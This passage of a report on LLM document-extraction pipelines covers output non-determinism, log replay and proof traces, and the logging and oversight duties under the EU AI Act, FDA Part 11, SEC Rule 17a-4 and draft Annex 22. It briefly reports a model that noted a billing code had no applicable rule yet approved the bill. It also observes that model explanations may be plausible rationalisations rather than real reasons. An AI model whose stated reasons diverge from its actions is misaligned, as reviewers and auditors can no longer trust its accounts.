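Token probabilities can shift between runs even when the output text stays the same, so *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures them directly. If a pipeline uses these probabilities in its confidence score, a field just above the acceptance threshold today could fall just below it tomorrow with the same value. The log should therefore contain the score that the software used.

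Engineers can make the output identical, at a cost:

- **Fixed order of addition.** Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, rewrote the basic calculations so that the batch size no longer matters. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), 1,000 runs of the small model Qwen3-8B then gave identical output, but throughput suffered by about 61.5%.
- **Checking and redoing.** The same paper describes LLM-42, a system that generates text at normal speed, verifies it and redoes the parts that differ. The extra cost is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need identical output.
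- **Fixed batches.** *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the size and layout of the batch constant for the requests that need protection. These then give identical output with standard software.

The last two methods suit a confined pipeline, which might need identical output only for proposed repairs. But all three require control over the server. *BlockLock*, published in November 2026, finds that current serving systems don't provide repeatable output in practice.

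A customer who uses a model through a company's interface has even less control. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that companies sometimes change the system behind the interface without notice. Some companies provide a seed, which fixes the random choices, and a fingerprint of the system's configuration, but the fingerprint changes often and the seed doesn't guarantee the same output. The guidelines recommend recording the model version, settings and date, and keeping the raw output.

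The raw output is the most valuable of these for a confined pipeline, because everything after the model's reply is ordinary code. An auditor can feed the stored reply through the same version of the guardrails and should get the same decision. This *replay* works even if the model is no longer available. It shows that the software treated the reply as its designers intended, though not that the model would give the same reply again. Mushkani and colleagues use the same approach and can regenerate every table and figure in their paper from archived records.

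Repeatability is also poor evidence that an answer is right, though it should reassure an auditor about the software. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) therefore measures whether a model repeats its answer separately from whether the answer is correct. Mushkani and colleagues asked four models to check 40 sets of construction documents, five times each, with three ways of selecting the evidence. On average, 86–93% of the five answers agreed with the most common one. Yet among the cases where at least four of the five agreed, between 43% and 80% of the decisions were wrong, depending on the model and the evidence.

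### Why a logged check is better evidence than an explanation

A pipeline can ask the model to explain its choice and store the explanation. In the cash flow example, the model might write that it chose 1,097 because the number is in the row for operating activities. This is true and sounds like a good reason, but it doesn't mention the column.

The logged check on the column heading is stronger evidence than a model's explanation because code compared the heading "2024" with the required period, and anyone with the document can repeat the comparison. An explanation is more text from the same model. It may describe what led to the answer or only give a plausible reason for it, and nothing in the pipeline tests which.

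The link between a model's explanation and its verdict can be weak. In the billing test, Qwen3-14B noted that one code had no applicable rule and still approved the bill. Hölter and colleagues asked for the explanation before the verdict so that the verdict could at least take it into account. They didn't score the explanations, so their results don't show how often the explanations were accurate.

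Mushkani and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving explanations out of their *proof trace*. The trace records the inputs that code used to calculate the result, so the recorded reason can't differ from the one that applied. A fact in the trace may still be wrong, because a model extracted it.

The reason codes in the OCBC system explain the confidence score. For each field, Jin and colleagues calculate how much every measurement raised or lowered the score. A reviewer might learn that it is low because the layout is unfamiliar, the two models disagree or the value is unusually far from its label. Anyone with the logged measurements and the same classifier can repeat the calculation, so the reason codes are much better evidence than a model's own account.

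However, the reason codes explain the score, not the extracted value. When Gemini took the issue date from a footer, the codes could show why the date scored low, but not why Gemini extracted it. Jin and colleagues write that such codes are "exactly the artifacts" needed for a regulator's review, but they didn't test whether the codes help reviewers find errors.

A model's explanation can still be worth keeping because it may help a reviewer find the right part of the page. The log should include it as part of the raw answer, but no guardrail should count it as evidence.

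### When does the EU AI Act apply?

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has detailed rules on logging and human oversight, but only for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a machine or medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants or deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits.

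Extracting figures from companies' annual reports isn't on the list, so a system like FinReporting would normally fall outside these rules. A parser that only follows rules written by people probably isn't an AI system under the Act, but adding a language model makes it one.

The question is harder for a pipeline that reads payslips for a bank's decisions on consumer loans. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. A system can qualify by performing only a narrow procedural task. The Act's recitals explain its articles but don't create duties. One of them, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu as *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*, gives the example of a system that "transforms unstructured data into structured data".

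That describes document extraction well, and confining the model strengthens the case for exemption. A model that may only copy a printed salary into an empty field has a narrow task, but one that judges whether an applicant's documents prove a stable income does much more, even if it also fills only one field. The exemption never covers a listed system that profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as their finances, health or behaviour. A system that both extracts the salary and calculates the credit score will be hard to call exempt.

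The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act, simplified the registration form for exempt systems but kept the duty to register them in an EU database. The provider must also document why the exemption applies, and authorities can ask to see this assessment. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or uses it under its own name.

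### Logging and oversight for high-risk systems

For a system that is high-risk, these are the main provisions on records and reviewers:

- **Article 12** requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help people to identify risks and major changes, and to monitor how the system works.
- **Article 14** requires a design that allows people to oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. The article names automation bias as something they should remain aware of.
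- **Articles 19 and 26** require providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 12 gives a detailed list of what a record must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, not for document extraction. The invented record above therefore goes well beyond the literal minimum. Six months may also be too short in practice, since an error in an annual report may go unnoticed until the next one appears.

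Article 14 is about giving people the means to oversee a system, and sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. Reviewers given every tool the article mentions might still miss many errors, as the workers in the emissions experiment did.

These rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them when the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026:

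| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Systems that are high-risk because of their purpose (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in use that public authorities are meant to use | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The amendment did not change Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26. However, the European Commission may limit duties such as logging and oversight for some regulated products where the law on those products already gives equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to say which duties and products this covers.

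A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. The systems for public authorities in the last row are an exception. In an extraction pipeline, replacing the model or letting it overwrite values marked OK might count as such a change. A version history would help show what changed and when.

Organisations also have little official guidance on how to comply. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a summary updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, on quality management, and none was available for logs.

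Every organisation that provides or uses AI systems, whether or not they are high-risk, must already take measures to support its staff's knowledge of AI. The amended Article 4 doesn't require any particular level of knowledge, but teaching reviewers about the errors they tend to miss would be a sensible way to meet this duty.

### Two American rules on electronic records

American law has older rules for electronic records, which apply whether or not a language model is involved. Two of them matter for extraction in medicine and finance.

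*21 CFR Part 11*, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation, covers electronic records that other FDA regulations require, such as many records of drug manufacturing and clinical trials. It doesn't cover an ordinary hospital record or invoice unless one of those regulations requires it. Its main audit trail provision, section 11.10(e), requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped records of when operators create, change or delete data. A change must not hide the earlier value, and the trail must last at least as long as the record.

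The section refers to operators' entries and actions, and it is not obvious that a model's repair counts as either. Logging the repair in the same way, with the software as its origin, is safer than arguing later about whether it counts. The reviewer's confirmation is clearly an operator's action. If the reviewer signs electronically, the record must show their name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval.

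Part 11 also requires organisations to validate their systems for accuracy, reliability and consistent performance. Consistency is harder to demonstrate when a model may answer differently on a second run. Storing the model's raw answer helps explain a past decision, but it can't show how the model will behave next time. In guidance from 2003, the FDA said it would enforce some Part 11 requirements selectively, including those on validation and audit trails. Other FDA regulations on the same records still apply.

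*SEC Rule 17a-4* applies to broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. It specifies which business records they must keep and for how long, often three or six years. Until the SEC changed the rule in 2022, firms had to store electronic records in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase. They can now use a system with a complete, time-stamped audit trail instead. The trail must include every change and deletion, the time of each action and, where applicable, the person responsible. It must also let the firm re-create the original record after a change.

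If a reviewer changed 1,097 to 1,284, the firm must be able to re-create the record as it was before the change. The rule doesn't require the model to produce 1,097 again, so a firm can comply even if the model's output varies between runs. The rule applies only to the records it lists. A data vendor or investor that extracts figures from public filings isn't covered merely because the SEC oversees those filings.

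### Annex 22 and medicines manufacturing

*Annex 22* is the artificial intelligence annex to the EU guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) for medicines. The European Commission published a draft for consultation in July 2025. The draft isn't binding and the final wording may differ, so manufacturers should check the current version of the guide before relying on the points below.

The draft is much stricter about language models than the AI Act. It would allow AI in critical tasks, those with a direct effect on patient safety, product quality or data integrity, only if the model no longer learns during use and always gives the same output for the same input. It states separately that language models and other generative AI should not perform these tasks. Even if a method such as *BlockLock* could make a language model's output repeatable, the model still should not be used for critical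 tasks under the draft.

For less critical tasks, the draft would allow language models if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable. For example, a confined model might help index old maintenance reports. But it could not fill in a missing measurement that decides whether a batch of medicine goes on sale, even if the quotation passed every check. The pipeline would have to leave that field empty and send it straight to a person.

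The draft also calls for manufacturers to record which features contributed to a model's decisions when they test it for critical use. The OCBC system's reason codes are meant to record this. But the codes would explain only the classifier that scores a value, and the draft would still exclude the language model that extracted it.

### What confinement contributes to each duty

A confined pipeline makes some of these duties easier to meet because code controls which answers take effect and can log each decision as it happens. It helps much less with duties that concern people, storage or the choice of task.

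| Duty | What the pipeline provides | What remains for the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, logging | An automatic record of every field | Deciding which events signal a risk, and keeping the logs |
| AI Act, oversight | Doubtful fields go to a person who can overrule the model | Competent reviewers with enough time and authority |
| AI Act, exemption | A short list of permitted actions, as evidence of a narrow task | The written assessment, registration and the question of profiling |
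| Part 11 | Earlier values and the time of each change | Validation, access control and valid signatures |
| Rule 17a-4 | A history from which to recover earlier versions | Identifying the required records and keeping them for years |
| Draft Annex 22 | A human check in less critical tasks | Keeping language models out of critical tasks |

None of these rules sets a maximum error rate for extracted fields. The AI Act comes closest, since Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and providers to state the level of accuracy in the instructions. The Act doesn't specify what level is appropriate for total debt or a drug dose, so the organisation has to choose its own target. To show that it meets the target, it has to check a sample of accepted values against the documents, because even a perfect log records only what the pipeline did.
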